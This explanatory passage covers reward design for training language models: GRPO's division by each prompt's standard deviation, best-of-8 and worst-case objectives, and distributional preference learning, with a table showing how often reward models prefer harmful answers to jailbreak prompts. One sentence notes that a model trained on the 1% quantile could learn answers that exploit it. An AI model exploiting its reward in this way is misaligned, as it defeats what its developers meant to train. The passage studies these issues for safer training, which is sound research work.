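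Real groups are small, which weakens the effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the size of GRPO's update on that prompt is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so it is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

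Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to 215,608 maths problems with known success rates. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the training signal from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The hardest quarter of the problems reached a success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But the simulation gave each problem its own parameter, so training on one problem could not affect another. It therefore shows that the division can speed up learning on hard problems, but doesn't measure how much worse a real model would do on other problems as a result.

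Experiments with real language models have found smaller differences. When Liu and colleagues removed both the standard deviation and a term that depended on answer length, accuracy stayed about the same and wrong answers became shorter, but removing the length term is the more likely cause of the shortening. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared three options on maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter model: dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing. All three performed similarly, and they chose the batch version because it was marginally better and keeps every prompt in the batch on the same scale.

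Their test counted every maths problem equally, so it couldn't detect a loss on prompts that matter more. For graded scores, the evidence so far leans against dividing by each prompt's spread. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* reports a diagnostic run in which rewards improved faster and peaked higher without the division. A designer who has put scores on a meaningful scale, for example through willingness to pay, should not divide this way, because that would erase the differences in importance between prompts.

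### Rewarding the best answer or guarding against the worst

For each prompt, the best-of-8 objective replaces the average over the model's sampled answers with the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers succeeds. It then averages over prompts as usual. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that several methods that adjust GRPO for this purpose implicitly maximise a transformed reward, and gives a recipe for deriving new methods from a chosen transform.

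This objective makes sense when something, such as a program's test suite, can pick out the right answer. It is a poor choice for a chatbot whose users read a single answer. Raising each answer's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 helps one user in ten but adds only 0.003 to the best-of-8 score.

A designer worried about bad cases could maximise the average over the worst few percent of prompts instead of the sum over all prompts. That would require knowing the unknown constants, because a prompt could fall into the worst few percent just because its constant is low. Wang and colleagues' transform avoids part of this problem by measuring every answer against a reference for the same prompt. A designer can also be cautious about a single answer when raters might disagree about it.

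### Raters with different aims

A gap of 1.0 between two answers' scores could mean that every rater slightly prefers the higher-scoring answer, or that 73% strongly prefer it and 27% strongly object to it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what the score means when the data leave out something that affects raters' choices, such as their identity or aims.

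In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score the response without it higher by log 4 ≈ 1.4.

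Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the learned scores rank answers by the average share of comparisons they win, a voting rule called the *Borda count*. This ranking can match the ranking by average utility, for instance when disagreement takes the same form for every answer, but no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone. Averaging the scores across prompts therefore averages the results of a separate Borda count for each prompt. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the Borda count.

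The problem also arises when a company combines data collected for different purposes. In one public data set from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this data to train reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They judged each answer by the 1% quantile of its distribution, the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below. This replaces the average over the raters' aims with something close to the worst case.

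| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, mean of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A jailbreak prompt is written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Using the quantile roughly halved the error rate of the ordinary combined model and slightly reduced helpfulness. These figures are for ranking existing answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a language model on the quantile, and a model trained that way could learn to give answers that exploit it.

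This kind of caution suits harmful answers, where one serious objection should outweigh moderate approval. But it would give a worse result in the Pell Grant example. Most students would rather not see the information, so a low quantile reflects their mild annoyance and ignores how much the information helps the others.
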